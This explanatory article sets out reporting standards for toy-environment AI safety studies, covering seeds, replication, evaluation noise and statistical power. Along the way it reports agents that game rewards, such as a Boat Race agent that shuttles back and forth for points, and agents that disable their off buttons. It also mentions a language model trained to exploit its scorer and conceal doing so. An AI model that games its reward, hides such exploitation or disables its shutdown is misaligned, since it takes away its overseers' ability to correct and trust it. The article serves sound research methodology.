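# Reporting standards for simulation studies of AI safety: seeds, parameter sweeps and reproducibility in toy environments

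## What is a toy-environment study of AI safety, and what can it claim?

A toy-environment study of AI safety is an experiment in which researchers place an AI system in a small artificial world and record whether it behaves safely. The world may be a grid of a few dozen squares, a physics simulation of one robot, a population of simulated traders or a game played in text. Such worlds are simple enough for a researcher to understand completely and to run many times with little computation. Some researchers use them to find out whether a particular unsafe behaviour occurs. Others use them to test a safety mechanism, which is a change to training, reward or design meant to prevent such behaviour.

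Because toy experiments take little time and computing power, it is also easy to publish too soon. One person with a laptop can train a program overnight, see it do something alarming or reassuring, and write up the result, but another run of the same code may come out differently. Reporting standards are conventions about what researchers should disclose so that readers can judge such a result: how many times they repeated the experiment, which settings they varied, what other explanations they ruled out, and where others can get the code.

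### Agents, runs and seeds

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program is called the agent, and the world it acts in is called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. An episode is the series of steps from a fresh start to an ending, such as when the agent reaches a goal or time runs out.

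The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a learning method repeatedly adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. During evaluation, the weights stay fixed and researchers score the trained agent's behaviour.

Researchers choose some of what goes into training, including the settings of the learning method, called hyperparameters. One hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each adjustment. Much of the rest is random, such as the starting weights and the actions the agent tries early on. A random-number generator produces this randomness, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The training seed fixes the random choices made during learning, and the evaluation seed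 fixes those made during testing. A run is one complete execution of the experiment, from fresh training to final score.

For example, Reveron-Fonseca's gridworld experiment in *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) used the training seed to fix the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the randomness in the agent's choice of actions. The trained agent then played 64 maps it had not trained on, and played them three more times with the same weights and new evaluation seeds.

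*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single rat in a maze, and a learning algorithm with fixed hyperparameters to a subspecies of rat. Any one rat may be unusually lazy, so a biologist who wants to describe the subspecies tests several. For the same reason, a researcher who wants to describe a learning method has to train several agents. The unit of replication is whatever a researcher must repeat independently to test a claim again, and in these studies it is usually the training run. Running a thousand episodes with one trained agent gives more data about that agent, but it does not replicate the training run.

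### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the company DeepMind, is the founding example of this kind of work. It introduces nine environments, each built around a way an agent can go wrong. Each environment is a gridworld, a flat board of at most ten by ten cells on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent loses one point per step by default, and in several of the environments it earns 50 points for entering a goal cell.

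Each environment computes two scores. The agent receives the observed reward, *R*, and learns to raise it. The hidden reward, *R\**, which the agent never sees, measures how well it does what the designers wanted. The paper calls this hidden reward the performance function. Without it, researchers could not tell from the score whether an agent was doing the task well or exploiting a loophole in the observed reward.

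The paper also uses the two scores to sort the environments into two classes. In robustness problems, *R* and *R\** are identical. The reward describes the right behaviour, and the difficulty lies in achieving it. In one such environment, the agent has to walk round a lake of lava whose edge shifts between training and testing. In specification problems, *R* and *R\** differ because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. In the absent-supervisor environment, for instance, the agent loses 30 points for taking a forbidden short cut, but only in the half of episodes in which a supervisor is present, whereas the hidden reward deducts the points every time.

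An agent earns more reward by overcoming a robustness problem, so it has an incentive to do so, but it has no incentive to correct a specification problem, where the reward itself is faulty. For this reason, Leike and colleagues give specification problems higher priority.

The paper defends the fairness of marking an agent on a score it cannot see by arguing that designers of real systems will also write rewards that miss part of what they want, and will still want the spirit of the instruction followed. That seems to describe the problem correctly, but it oddly puts the burden on the agent. An ordinary reinforcement learner that fails a specification problem has done what its designers built it to do, so the failure is evidence about the combination of learner and reward.

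The Boat Race environment reproduces, in very few moves, a fault from the video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes the original game, in which the player's score does not directly depend on progress around the course. In the gridworld version, a boat sits on a short circular track where some tiles carry arrows pointing clockwise. The designers want the boat to complete laps. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and loses the usual one point per step.

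Suppose the boat goes round clockwise, as intended. Arrow tiles alternate with plain ones, so it gains 3 points on every second step and loses 1 point on every step. Over 100 steps, its observed reward is 150 minus 100, or 50 points. Now suppose the boat repeatedly enters the first arrow tile and steps back until the episode ends. It gains and loses points at the same rate, so its observed reward is also 50. The hidden reward is clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement, which comes to zero in the second case.

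Leike and colleagues trained two learning methods that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, on this environment, and both learned to shuttle back and forth. The researchers ran 20 training seeds per method, then removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs because training with A2C sometimes collapses. This left 15 runs per method. The removal does little harm to the finding that agents learn to shuttle, but the remaining runs cannot show how often a method goes wrong, because runs were removed for performing badly. Patterson and colleagues similarly advise caution about dropping outliers in reinforcement learning, because machine-learning researchers usually don't know why a run performed poorly, whereas an animal laboratory may know of a gene that explains a poor performer.

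### Four kinds of study

Gridworlds with trained agents are the oldest kind of toy-environment study, and simple physics tasks belong with them because they use the same method. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a current example, with eight simulated robot tasks. It rewards the agent for doing the task and separately counts costs, such as collisions or speeding. A policy is called safe when its total cost in an episode stays below 25. Unlike in a hidden-reward set-up, the agent can learn from the costs as well as the reward, so the tasks test whether it can follow a safety rule the designers have stated while still doing the task. Each result comes from ten training seeds unless the paper states otherwise, with 128 evaluation episodes for the final policy.

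A second kind of study places a language model in a text environment. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used text versions of the gridworlds, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) adds office tasks with the same hazards, such as a database migration. Researchers often test an already trained model without training it further, and in those studies a run is a test rather than a training run.

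In agent-based and game-theoretic simulations, the researcher writes rules for a population of simple actors, lets them interact over many rounds and records what happens to the group. For example, a researcher might simulate a few hundred firms, each choosing between cautious and hasty development, and count how many cautious firms survive. If no actor learns, there is no training run to repeat, so the unit of replication is one whole simulation from start to finish.

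The last kind, the model organism, borrows its name from biology. It is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can study it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to laboratory mice with induced diseases, on which medical researchers test treatments before giving them to people. The post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which argued for this line of work, uses the phrase "in vitro demonstrations" of dangerous failures. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), for example, released a language model that exploits errors in the automatic scorer used to train it and conceals that it does so. Other teams can now check whether their auditing methods uncover what the model conceals, although a success would show only that the method works on this one model.

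### An invented example: the off-button gridworld

Researchers have often used toy environments to study whether a designer can stop an agent from disabling its own off button. In the 2017 off-switch environment, the direct route to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode, and a detour crosses a button that disables the tile. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) report in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went directly to the goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained gridworld agents with a reward that should leave them indifferent to how long an episode lasts.

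The off-button gridworld is an example of this family, and both the environment and its figures are invented for illustration. An agent starts on a seven-by-seven grid and can reach a goal in 10 steps. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. In half of the episodes, a supervisor presses the off button after the fourth step, which ends the episode. The agent cannot tell beforehand whether this will happen. It can disable the button for the rest of the episode by visiting a cell in a dead end two steps from the start, which adds four steps to its journey.

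The agent might go there because disabling the button gives it a higher average score. If it leaves the button alone, it scores 50 − 10 = 40 points in half of the episodes and −4 in the other half, an average of 18. If it disables the button, it scores 50 − 14 = 36 points every time.

The safety mechanism is a penalty of *w* points, which the environment subtracts from the observed reward on the step that disables the button. The researcher chooses *w*, and setting it to 0 removes the mechanism. Disabling the button earns 36 − *w* points, so a perfect learner would disable it when *w* is below 18 and leave it alone when *w* is above 18. A trained network may behave differently, because it can settle early on either route and stay there.

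One run consists of 200,000 training steps with a new training seed, followed by 1,000 evaluation episodes with the weights fixed. The hidden reward for an episode is 1 if the agent leaves the button alone and 0 if it disables the button. The outcome of a run is its failure rate, the share of evaluation episodes in which the agent disables the button.

A second, accompanying measurement is how often the agent reaches the goal in episodes without a button press. An agent that stands still never presses the button, but it also never reaches the goal. Something similar happened in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which gave agents 1 point for reaching a goal and subtracted a penalty, with adjustable weight λ, for actions that changed how well the agent could pursue other, randomly drawn goals. In one of its gridworlds, the agent could disable its off switch.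 The full method left the switch alone. A simpler variant left it alone only when λ was above 1, which made reaching the goal worth a negative number of points (1 − λ). At those weights, the agent never finished an episode by reaching the goal in any of the environments.

### Five kinds of claim

A researcher might make five different claims based on a study like this one. They sound alike in an abstract but need very different evidence.

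| Claim | In the off-button gridworld | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | Training can produce an agent that disables its button | One run that shows the failure, checked for errors |
| One method does better than another | Agents trained with the penalty disable the button less often than agents trained without it | Many runs of each method, under equal conditions |
| A failure is rare | With the penalty, fewer than one run in a hundred produces an agent that disables the button | Enough runs that a more frequent failure would almost certainly have appeared |
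| A named mechanism causes the effect | The penalty works because it makes disabling the button costly, and not because it makes the agent slow to move at all | Control runs that change one thing at a time |
| The effect holds in realistic systems | A similar penalty would keep a deployed system from interfering with its overseers | Evidence from outside the toy environment |

One run is enough for the first claim because the claim is only that something exists. Someone has to verify the run by replaying the episode, confirming that the agent entered the cell while the button was live, and ruling out a fault in the scoring code. After that, the finding stands even if a second researcher trains fifty agents and none of them touches the button. Patterson and colleagues call this sort of work a demonstration and count it as a legitimate part of science. They see harm when people conflate demonstrations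 with scientific studies, which set out to understand how a method behaves.

The same run cannot support the second claim, because it includes no agent trained without the penalty for comparison. Adding one such agent hardly helps, since two agents trained by the same method may differ if their seeds do. Implementation details can matter as much as chance. Rainbow's good behaviour in the off-switch environment depended on a small change Leike and colleagues made to their implementation, which had Rainbow learn from the action the environment forced on it rather than the one it had tried to take. The claim that Rainbow is safer than A2C in this environment is therefore about that version of Rainbow.

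Showing that a failure is rare is harder still, and one clean training run is weak evidence for it. If half of all training runs produced an agent that disables its button, a single run would come out clean half the time. Testing that agent for longer does not solve the problem, because the extra episodes only measure that agent's behavior more precisely. A run that does show the failure proves only that the rate is above zero, whether it is one in two or one in a million.

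A run shows what an agent did, but it may not reveal the mechanism, because several causes may lead to the same behaviour. Reveron-Fonseca found that an agent whose network carries a memory from step to step beat a memory-free agent by 25 percentage points in a world where much is out of sight. Most of that advantage came from being able to track time, rather than from memory helping the agent find things. Episodes in that world stop at a fixed limit and the reward shrinks as time passes, so it helps to be able to count steps. When a memory-free agent of the same size received the time step as an extra input, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory. More runs of the original comparison would have measured the 25-point gap more precisely without explaining it.

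The fifth claim concerns external validity, which no number of runs inside the grid can establish. Leike and colleagues argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a world this simple is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one, so the gridworlds can serve as minimal checks. Passing is much weaker evidence, and they warn in the same paper that such tests can reveal a problem but can never show that there is none.

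## Why does the same experiment give different results when it is repeated?

A comparison of two methods needs many runs because the same method can give different results each time. Suppose a researcher trains two agents in the off-button gridworld with the same code and a penalty of 10 points, so that the agents differ only in their random choices. One agent wanders into the dead end early in training, scores better afterwards, and learns to disable the button every time. The other finds the direct route to the goal first, settles on it, and never discovers the higher-scoring route.

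A small difference between two agents' early experiences leads to different policies, which lead to different experiences, and the agents become increasingly different. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) call this the cascading effect in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learners are especially prone to it because an agent's own behaviour determines the data it learns from.

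### Where the randomness comes from

The earliest random choice is the network's starting weights. These make an untrained network more likely to take some actions than others, so one agent may begin by drifting left and another right, and they gather different experience from the first episode.

Agents also have to explore by trying actions that don't look best so far. Nagarajan and colleagues studied deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action. Their agents began by choosing every action at random, and the share of random actions fell to one in ten over the first million frames of the game. In A2C, the network instead gives each action a probability, and the program draws an action from those probabilities.

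The order of the training data also affects the result. A deep Q-learning program typically stores the agent's last million steps and trains the network on small random samples of them, known as minibatches. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so training on the same experiences in a different order produces a different network.

The environment can also be random. It may generate new walls, starting positions or traffic for every episode, and it may respond unpredictably to the agent's actions. In the 2018 version of a standard collection of Atari games, the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers can't always control this randomness. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated drivers to keep collisions within a limit. They found that one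 simulator, MetaDrive, could reshuffle the traffic at every reset regardless of the seed they supplied, and that another, Bullet Safety-Gym, had no working way to set the starting state. They fixed the traffic in MetaDrive and started a fresh copy of the simulator for each test episode, but in Bullet Safety-Gym they could only accept random starts and run more episodes.

Randomness also enters when researchers test the finished agent. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, an agent with the same weights on the same map can succeed once and fail the next time. Researchers can remove this randomness by making the agent always take the most probable action, but in a deterministic environment, every test episode with the same starting position will then be identical. Nagarajan and colleagues dealt with this by starting each of their 100 test episodes from a different position.

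Even with all these choices fixed, the computer can introduce differences. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order varies from one execution to the next. The resulting difference matters only when two actions are almost tied, because it can then change which action the agent takes, and that change cascades through later steps.

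Estimates of how much the machine affects results vary widely. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers and found that GPU randomness caused more variation than the starting weights or the order of the minibatches. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026), which studies programs that search for useful molecules, reports that differences between seeds outweighed machine effects in every comparison inspected. The software and tasks were different, so other researchers can't apply either result directly to their own experiments, but they can measure the effect by running one seed several times on one machine.

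To measure the effect of each source of variation separately, Nagarajan and colleagues wrote a fully deterministic version of deep Q-learning and let one source vary at a time. They trained five agents per source on the game Breakout, for 20 million steps each. A single source was enough to make the agents' performance differ substantially. So a researcher who fixes the starting weights but leaves exploration random, or the reverse, can still get substantially different results.

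### What a fixed seed guarantees

A typical program contains several random-number generators, and the researcher has to seed each one. The routine in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets seeds for Python, the numerical library NumPy, and the neural-network library PyTorch on both the CPU and the GPU. It can also switch PyTorch to deterministic operations, with a warning that this may slow training and may not cover every operation. Nagarajan and colleagues also used separate generators for exploration, minibatch sampling and the environment. With one shared generator, an extra draw anywhere in the program would shift every random number after it.

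When researchers manage all this, reruns match exactly. Reveron-Fonseca repeated six pilot runs on the same laptop, and the final weights agreed bit for bit. In some set-ups, however, results also depend on timing, which no seed controls. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) studied Gazebo, a robot simulator that usually exchanges messages with the learning program through separate software. Message delays vary, so an action may reach the simulated robot several physics steps late. Over 100 trials from identical starting states, the robot's paths drifted apart. When the researchers combined the simulator and the learner in a single program that advanced them in step, five runs with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint.

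Results that match exactly on one machine may not match on another. In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) ran a large parameter sweep twice on a computing cluster, with identical code and seeds. In one part of the experiment, several simulated agents learned side by side and sometimes collided. In that sweep, 443 of the 832 results differed between the two runs, and the other 389 were identical to the last bit.

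The cluster contained more than one type of processor, and the two sweeps had distributed the work differently. To test whether this was the cause, Malomgré and Simoens ran one case twice on each of two processor types. One type gave 1.604167 collisions both times, and the other gave 2.000000 both times. They conclude that the hardware is part of the experiment's configuration. Averages over eight seeds differed much less between the two sweeps, by about 4%, so a reader who can't reproduce a single run may still be able to reproduce the average.

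Researchers also cannot tell from a single seed whether a result is typical. Haridevan and colleagues trained five more agents with five different seeds, and the final scores had a standard deviation of about 7% of their mean. When all five runs used the same seed, the standard deviation was zero because the runs were identical. Exact repetition helps researchers find bugs and check that published code produces the published numbers, but they need to change the seed to learn how a method usually behaves.

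### One method that looked like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, gave an early demonstration of how misleading differences between seeds can be. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same method, TRPO, and the same hyperparameters, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

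A t test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Averaged over the training period, the test gave a probability of 0.0016, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Both groups used the same method, so this was a false positive. Published comparisons at the time commonly used five or fewer runs per method.

There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will show a larger difference between the groups than others. The demonstration therefore shows that five runs per method can mislead badly, but not how often they will.

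Repeated experiments still give different results, in measures of safety as well as performance. Tetteh and Fleming compared five pairs of identically configured runs of a simulated racing task. Reward differed by as much as 47% within a pair, and in four of the five pairs the safety cost differed more than twofold at some point in training.

They also replicated their own experiment by accident. Their method adds a reward bonus when a separate image-recognition model rates the scene as looking safe. On MetaDrive's hardest level, it lowered the share of catastrophic episodes, those whose collision cost exceeded four times the permitted budget, from 31.6% to 19.4%. A second set of runs was meant to test a recalibrated bonus, but the recalibration did not take effect, so these runs used the original settings. The catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7.5 percentage points on the easy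 level, 6.8 on the medium level and 8.2 on the hard level. On the four training seeds that both hard-level sets used, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement they reported.

This doesn't refute the improvement, which rests on ten training seeds per method and has a 95% interval that excludes zero (3.2 to 21.8 points). Tetteh and Fleming treat the direction of the effect as detectable but its size as imprecise, which seems right. If they had run only the four shared seeds, they could easily have mistaken a difference between repetitions for a safety gain.

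### Separating seeds, maps and evaluation noise

When two agents' scores differ, the difference may come from training, from the maps in the test, or from chance during the test, so running more seeds may not be the best remedy. Reveron-Fonseca measured these sources separately in a gridworld experiment. The agent has 32 steps to pick up a red ball on a seven-by-seven grid that also contains a green key, and it sees only a small area in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca trained 60 agents, one with memory and one without for each of 30 training seeds, and tested them all on the same 64 maps, in the original test and the three replays. All the training and testing took about 6.5 hours on one laptop.

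On average, the agents with memory succeeded on 84.0% of the maps and the agents without memory on 58.9%. The agents with memory did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other, so the choice of seed clearly does not explain the gap.

To see what lies behind the scores, Reveron-Fonseca used a model from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that researchers developed for school tests and ratings. It treats each outcome as a sum:

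outcome = overall average + seed effect + map effect + seed-by-map effect + evaluation noise

The outcome is 1 if the agent picks up the ball and 0 if it doesn't. The seed effect is large if some training runs produce better agents than others, and the map effect is large if some maps are hard for every agent. The seed-by-map effect is large if some agents do unusually well or badly on particular maps. Evaluation noise is the variation in results when the same agent plays the same map more than once.

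The three replays help separate these effects. If an agent fails on one map in one replay and succeeds in the next two, the difference can only be noise, because its weights haven't changed. If it succeeds every time on a map that defeats most other agents, that suggests a seed-by-map effect. To estimate the seed effect, the method takes the spread between the agents' average scores and subtracts the spread that the other effects alone would produce.

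For the memory-free agent, the estimated variances per episode were 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0911 for the map, 0.0184 for seed-by-map and 0.1313 for noise. Noise looks dominant here, but a run's score averages over 64 maps, which shrinks it. On a fixed set of maps that all agents share, the difficulty of the maps doesn't separate one agent from another, so the variance between seeds in a single test is:

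0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64 = 0.00320 + 0.00029 + 0.00205 = 0.00554

Noise contributes 0.00205 of this variation, or 37%. Its share is 16% for the agent with memory and 25% for the gap between the two agents on the same seed. Most of the variation in final success therefore reflects real differences between training runs.

The result is very different for another common summary of the same runs, a yes/no verdict on whether the agent "acquired" the task. The rule required a success rate of at least 75% at two consecutive checks during training. Of the 30 agents with memory, 26 met this standard, and none of the memory-free agents did. But each check consisted of one episode on each of 32 maps, so a single episode could change the score by about 3 percentage points and move an agent across the threshold. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints, the verdict changed for 8 of the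 30 agents with memory. He estimates that 76% of the variation in the verdict is evaluation noise, and the data are even compatible with no seed effect. Any rule that calls an agent safe when its score is below a limit will have the same weakness if many agents score close to that limit.

These proportions determine how many runs a study needs. The table gives the number of paired training seeds needed to detect a true gap of a given size with 80% statistical power. The last column shows the effect of evaluating every checkpoint three times instead of once.

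| Measure | Noise share of the gap | Seeds for a 5-point gap | Seeds for a 10-point gap | Seeds for a 20-point gap | 10-point gap, three evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 25% | 43 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Average success over the whole of training | 19% | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "Acquired", yes or no | 76% | 369 | 93 | 24 | 46 |

Detecting a 10-point gap in final success takes 11 seeds. Detecting a 10-point gap in the share of seeds that acquire the task (the yes/no verdict) takes 93, although both measures come from the same agents. Extra evaluations halve the number of seeds needed for the verdict, because most of its variation is evaluation noise. They barely help with final success, where most of the variation comes from training. The average over the whole of training needs the fewest seeds, but it depends on how fast agents learn as well as how well they behave at the end,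 so a gap in that average does not necessarily mean a gap in final success.

Claims about maps outside the test need something else again. If a researcher claims only that one agent beats another on these 64 maps, all the agents face the same maps and a hard map counts against everyone. If the claim is about maps of this kind in general, the 64 maps are themselves a sample, and another 64 might be easier or harder. For one agent's average success, the uncertainty then becomes:

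variance of the average = seed/S + seed-by-map/(S × M) + noise/(S × M × E) + map/M

Here S is the number of seeds, M the number of maps and E the number of evaluations. The last term doesn't contain S, so adding seeds can't reduce it. For the memory-free agent it is 0.0911/64, which alone makes the 95% interval extend about 7 points on either side. Narrowing that to 5 points on either side would take about 140 maps, even with unlimited seeds.

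Map difficulty only partly cancels in the gap between two agents' scores, because some maps favour the agent with memory more than others do. Estimating that gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for the fixed maps, but 178 for new maps if the researcher keeps to 64 maps. Using more maps would be more sensible than running that many seeds.

The numbers come from one task, one learning method and two small networks, so another study can't assume that 11 is the right number of seeds. It can still use the procedure Reveron-Fonseca suggests, which is to run a short pilot with repeated evaluations, estimate the variances, and then decide whether to use the remaining computing time on seeds, maps or evaluations.

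### Why episodes do not count as runs

A claim that a penalty prevents agents from learning to disable the button is about training, so the unit of replication is the training run. A common error is to train a few agents, test each for many episodes, and then calculate the uncertainty as if every episode were a separate test of the method.

Episodes from the same run resemble each other because they share the same weights. Let *r* be the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same run, and *m* the number of episodes per run. If episodes were independent, the average of *m* episodes would have a variance of σ²/*m*, where σ² is the variance of a single episode. Because each episode is also correlated with the other *m* − 1, the variance is larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

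design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would provide the same information. Suppose a researcher trains one agent on each of 5 seeds and tests each agent for 100 episodes, and the correlation between episodes from the same agent is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 500 episodes provide as much information as about 46 independent ones.

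Running more episodes per seed doesn't help much. With 1,000 episodes per seed, the total rises to 5,000, but the effective number rises only from 46 to just under 50. It can never exceed the number of seeds divided by *r*, which here is 5/0.1 = 50. Spreading the original 500 episodes over 50 seeds, with 10 episodes each, raises the effective number to about 263. Training 50 agents takes longer than training five, but in a toy environment it may still take only hours.

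Tetteh and Fleming publish a catastrophe rate for every training seed, so readers can calculate the correlation between episodes from the same seed in a real safety study. On the hard level, the ten runs without the image-based bonus had rates between 14% and 60%, each from 50 test episodes. These rates imply a within-seed correlation of about 0.057 and a design effect of 3.8, so the 500 episodes give about as much information as 130 independent ones. Treating all episodes as independent would have put the 12.2-point improvement between about 7 and 18 points. Tetteh and Fleming resampled whole training runs instead and obtained an interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points, which shows that even a correlation that looks negligible can make an interval nearly twice as wide.

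In the off-button gridworld the correlation could be far higher, because an agent tends to settle on one route and keep to it. Suppose that five runs with a penalty of 25 points have failure rates of 0%, 0%, 1%, 0% and 98%, each over 1,000 episodes. Pooling the 5,000 episodes gives a failure rate of 19.8%, which appears accurate to within about 1 percentage point. But the within-seed correlation in these figures is about 0.97, so the 5,000 episodes provide only about as much information as five independent ones. The researcher has observed one training run in five go wrong, which is compatible with a true share of bad runs anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

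## How many seeds does a comparison of two methods need?

If each training run counts as one observation, the number of runs a study needs depends on how much runs of the same method differ and how small a difference between methods the researcher wants to detect. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two versions of the penalty in the off-button gridworld works better. They train several agents with each version, one per training seed, and record each agent's failure rate. The two average failure rates will almost never be equal, even if the versions work equally well, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to attribute to chance.

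### False positives, false negatives and power

The researcher can wrongly conclude that the versions differ (a false positive) or fail to detect a real difference (a false negative).

Researchers usually control false positives by running a *t* test or similar test and calling a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the test's assumptions hold, a comparison of two identical methods will give a false positive 5% of the time.

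Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. The usual target is 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the difference (a false negative).

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the interval for the difference between two methods excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends reporting the size of the difference and its interval first and the p-value last, because with enough seeds even a trivial difference becomes significant. He also advises plotting the interval for the difference itself. The two methods' separate error bars, which readers often compare by eye, can overlap even when the difference is significant.

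### Calculating the number of seeds

Let *s* be the standard deviation of failure rates between seeds, *n* the number of seeds per method, and *d* the true difference the researcher wants to detect. The average of *n* runs has a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the difference between two independent averages has a variance of 2*s*²/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one:

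standard error = *s*√(2/*n*)

To be significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But the observed difference varies from study to study, and in one study out of five it falls more than 0.84 standard errors below *d*. For 80% power, *d* therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of seeds per method:

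*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *s*² / *d*²

Suppose, for illustration, that failure rates in the off-button gridworld have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 10-point difference takes 15.7 seeds per method, which rounds up to 16, or 32 runs in total. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 63 seeds per method, because halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds.

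These numbers are slightly too low. They use the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution, which would be right if the researcher already knew *s*, but in practice the researcher estimates *s* from the same few runs. Student's *t* distribution accounts for this extra uncertainty. With five seeds per method, for example, it raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.31. For studies of the size considered here, adding one seed per method corrects for this well enough, giving 17 and 64.

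Pairing can reduce the number of runs. In a paired comparison, the researcher trains one agent with each method on the same seed and analyses the difference within each pair. If a seed produces a difficult start for both agents, the difficulty cancels out. When the two failure rates in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2*s*²(1 − ρ) instead of 2*s*². With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 8 pairs for a 10-point difference, or 16 runs instead of 32. The small-sample correction is larger here and raises the number of pairs to 10.

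Pairing helps only if sharing a seed makes the two agents' results correlated. Krishnamachari recommends generating the random features of the environment once and replaying them for both methods, while each method uses a separate generator for its own random choices. Even then, the cascading effect can leave the results almost unrelated, so researchers should estimate the correlation in a pilot study before relying on it.

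The table shows the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power for a given number of seeds when *s* is 10 points. The values include the small-sample correction.

| Seeds per method | Separate seeds | Paired seeds, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 17 points |
| 10 | 13 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 9 points | 7 points |
| 30 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 3 points |

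When *s* is 10 points, a study with five seeds per method has only about a 29% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. The differences that do reach significance in such a small study tend to be overestimates. An observed difference has to reach about 15 points to be significant, so if the true difference is 5 points, any significant result will be about three times the true value or more.

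*s* is the hardest quantity to know in advance, and 10 points may be far too low for a safety measure. In the five invented runs at the end of the previous section, where one agent went badly wrong, the failure rates have a standard deviation of about 44 points. With that spread, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 300 seeds per method. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost always too few for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed, as they are here.

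Researchers testing a safety mechanism often want to show that two methods perform the same, for example that the penalty doesn't change how often the agent reaches its goal. A nonsignificant difference doesn't show this, because a very small study can miss even a large difference. Krishnamachari's alternative is to choose a margin before the experiment and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. In the off-button gridworld, a researcher might accept a change of up to 5 points in the goal-reaching rate. If *s* is 10 points and the penalty truly has no effect, the researcher needs about 84 seeds per method for an 80% chance that the 95% interval will fit inside that margin. Showing that a mechanism doesn't harm performance can therefore take more runs than showing that it works.

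### How a test found a difference between identical algorithms

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two algorithms on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using five seeds for each. They obtained a p-value of 0.031 with Welch's *t* test, which allows the two algorithms to have different spreads.

Colas and colleagues also used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For each method, a program draws five results at random from the original five, allowing repeats. It records the difference between the two methods' averages and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences forms the confidence interval, which here ran from 259 to 1,564 points of reward. Both tests showed a significant difference, even though the two algorithms were a single implementation of DDPG, a standard learning method for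 continuous movements, run under two names.

Henderson and colleagues split ten runs only once, and a test that allows false positives 5% of the time could have produced theirs by chance. To estimate how often false positives occur in practice, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and counted how often a test found a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's test came closer, at slightly more than 5%.

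The bootstrap did worse because five runs seldom include the extremes of a method's performance, and resampling can't add results that weren't observed. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Krishnamachari prefers the bootstrap by default but switches to a *t* interval below about eight runs. Their thresholds differ, but neither would use the bootstrap for the three to five runs that many papers report. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer's *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extends the comparison to more tests and measures how each one's false-positive rate and power change with the number of seeds.

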